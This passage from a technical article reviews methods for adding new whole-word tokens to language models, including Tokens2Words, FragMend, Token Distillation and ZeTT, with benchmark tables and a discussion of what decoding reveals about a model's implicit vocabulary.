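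|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 85.3 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 |
| Gujarati | 82.8 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 68.9 |
| Odia | 86.0 | 82.3 | 78.5 | 81.9 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Burmese | 81.9 | 82.6 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 72.8 | 61.6 |

Mehta and colleagues describe the loss relative to Tokens2Words as small, which matches the results of the topic test. But on the reading test, FragMend scored 10 to 11 points below Tokens2Words in Odia and Burmese, and 19 points below the original model in Odia. The reading test is probably the better measure of how well the new tokens work, because a few familiar words can reveal a sentence's topic, while questions about a passage usually depend on details.

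The savings are also smaller when the model writes. The tokenizer automatically uses the new tokens in text the model reads, but the model has to choose them when it writes, and it often uses the old tokens instead. In Hindi translations, the new tokens reduced the number of generated tokens by 12.4%, although using them wherever possible would have reduced it by 37.6%. Translation became 15% faster in Hindi and 13% faster in Odia, but only 3% faster in Persian.

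### Learning an embedding from the model's behaviour

Instead of taking a vector from inside the model, a developer can search for an input embedding that has the same effect as the word's pieces. Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, do this by comparing two runs. In one, the model reads a text in its original tokens. In the other, a single new token replaces the pieces of the word. The method adjusts the new embedding $e$ until the hidden states at the tokens after the word match as closely as possible:

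$$\min_{e}\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} \big\lVert H_e(s')_i - H(s)_j \big\rVert^2$$

Here $s$ is the original text, $s'$ is the shorter version, and $M$ pairs the positions of the same token in the two. In "a palatable meal", the original tokenizer splits "palatable" into "_pal", "at" and "able", so "meal" is the fifth token in $s$ and the third in $s'$. The method compares the states at those two positions and adjusts $e$ to reduce the difference, while the model's weights stay fixed. Dobler and colleagues start $e$ at the average of the pieces' embeddings and use up to 25 short snippets per word. Processing 2,500 words takes less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

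They compared several methods on eight models with three to eight billion parameters, from the Mistral, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. They added about 2,600 biomedical words and, in four models, about 11,600 French words. The biomedical and French questions were multiple choice. Each model also defined the new biomedical words, and a larger model judged whether the definitions were right. All figures are percentages, averaged over the models.

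| Embeddings | Biomedical questions | Correct definitions | French questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokens | 66.5 | 95.8 | 73.2 |
| Random | 57.5 | 0.1 | 52.7 |
| Average of pieces | 60.8 | 18.6 | 61.5 |
| Trained to predict the next token | 63.0 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| Token Distillation | 64.6 | 74.4 | 72.9 |

Defining the words is a more revealing test than answering the biomedical questions. Models with random embeddings still answered over half the questions, because they could use the rest of the prompt, but they could define almost none of the words. Token Distillation's 74.4% average on definitions includes a score of zero for Llama-3.2-3B, because the method produced an embedding with a very large norm for that model. The other seven models averaged 85%. Combining the method with next-token training prevented this failure.

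Dobler and colleagues also tested ZeTT, a method by Minixhofer and colleagues that trains a separate network to predict the embeddings of new tokens. The network needs only one pass per token, so it is faster than Token Distillation. But each language model needs its own network, which takes a lot of computation to train and may not suit every kind of text. On the three models that had a ZeTT network available, ZeTT averaged 65.0% on the biomedical questions, against 65.9% for Token Distillation. The gap was much larger for names and phrases of several words, such as "spill the beans", which ZeTT's network had probably not seen in training. The models correctly defined 23% of these with ZeTT and 67% with Token Distillation. Applying Token Distillation to ZeTT's embeddings worked slightly better than either method alone.

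Token Distillation cannot supply output vectors, because the original model has no score for the new token, which leaves nothing to imitate. It therefore shortens only the text that a model reads. It also works badly for short, ambiguous fragments such as "ed", and it cannot help with words that the original model does not understand.

### Whether a working token reveals a stored word

The new tokens show that one vector can represent a word well enough for the model to use it in ordinary text, but they are weaker evidence that the model already had such a representation. Token Distillation finds each word's vector by training, which can adjust thousands of numbers. Morand and colleagues trained vectors that made a model write out almost any name of reasonable length, so a suitable vector can exist even if the model never produces it when reading the name's tokens. Tokens2Words gives more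 direct evidence because its vectors come from the model's own processing of the word.

Later training makes it harder to judge how much of the success comes from the starting vector. In one experiment, Dobler and colleagues added 1,000 Arabic tokens to Mistral-7B, which cut the number of tokens needed to encode Arabic text by 36%. They then trained the embeddings, the output vectors and the first and last layers on about 260 million tokens.

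| Starting embeddings | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original tokens | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| Average of pieces | 36.2% | 45.4% |
| Token Distillation | 44.2% | 47.5% |

The average of the pieces was eight points behind Token Distillation before training and only two points behind afterwards. A model can thus learn to use a new token almost as well from a poor starting point. The scores in the Tokens2Words and FragMend experiments also came after some training, but it was less extensive and left all the layers frozen.

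Dobler and colleagues found that Tokens2Words could not decode 50% to 75% of the French words they tested, depending on the model. Token Distillation added all of the words, and the models then answered French questions almost as well as with the original tokens. The models must therefore have understood many French words that Tokens2Words could not decode, so a failure to decode a word is weak evidence that the model's implicit vocabulary lacks it.

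The number of words found also depends on how well a model follows the decoding prompt. Mehta and colleagues found that larger Qwen3.5 models generally saved more tokens, but the four-billion-parameter version saved less than expected. In a sample of its attempts to repeat Gujarati words, nearly half contained "thinking" text or instructions that were not in the prompt, which never happened with the two-billion-parameter version. The larger model probably knew more words but was worse at repeating them.

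Token Distillation gives some evidence that Llama-3-8B-Instruct assembles words early. Dobler and colleagues usually matched the hidden states after the last layer, but in this model they also got good results by matching the states after layer four. If the model combined a word's pieces only much later, an embedding fitted to these early states should have missed most of the word's meaning. But the scores are averages over biomedical questions, which depend only partly on the new words, so they do not show that every word is assembled by layer four.

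A more direct test of the implicit vocabulary would compare words that can be decoded with words that cannot, matched for frequency and number of tokens. Both sets would go through the mapping step of Tokens2Words without any later training. The undecoded words would need a vector from a fixed layer, since the method normally chooses the layer by decoding. If the decoded words worked much better as new tokens, the difference would have to come from the hidden states.
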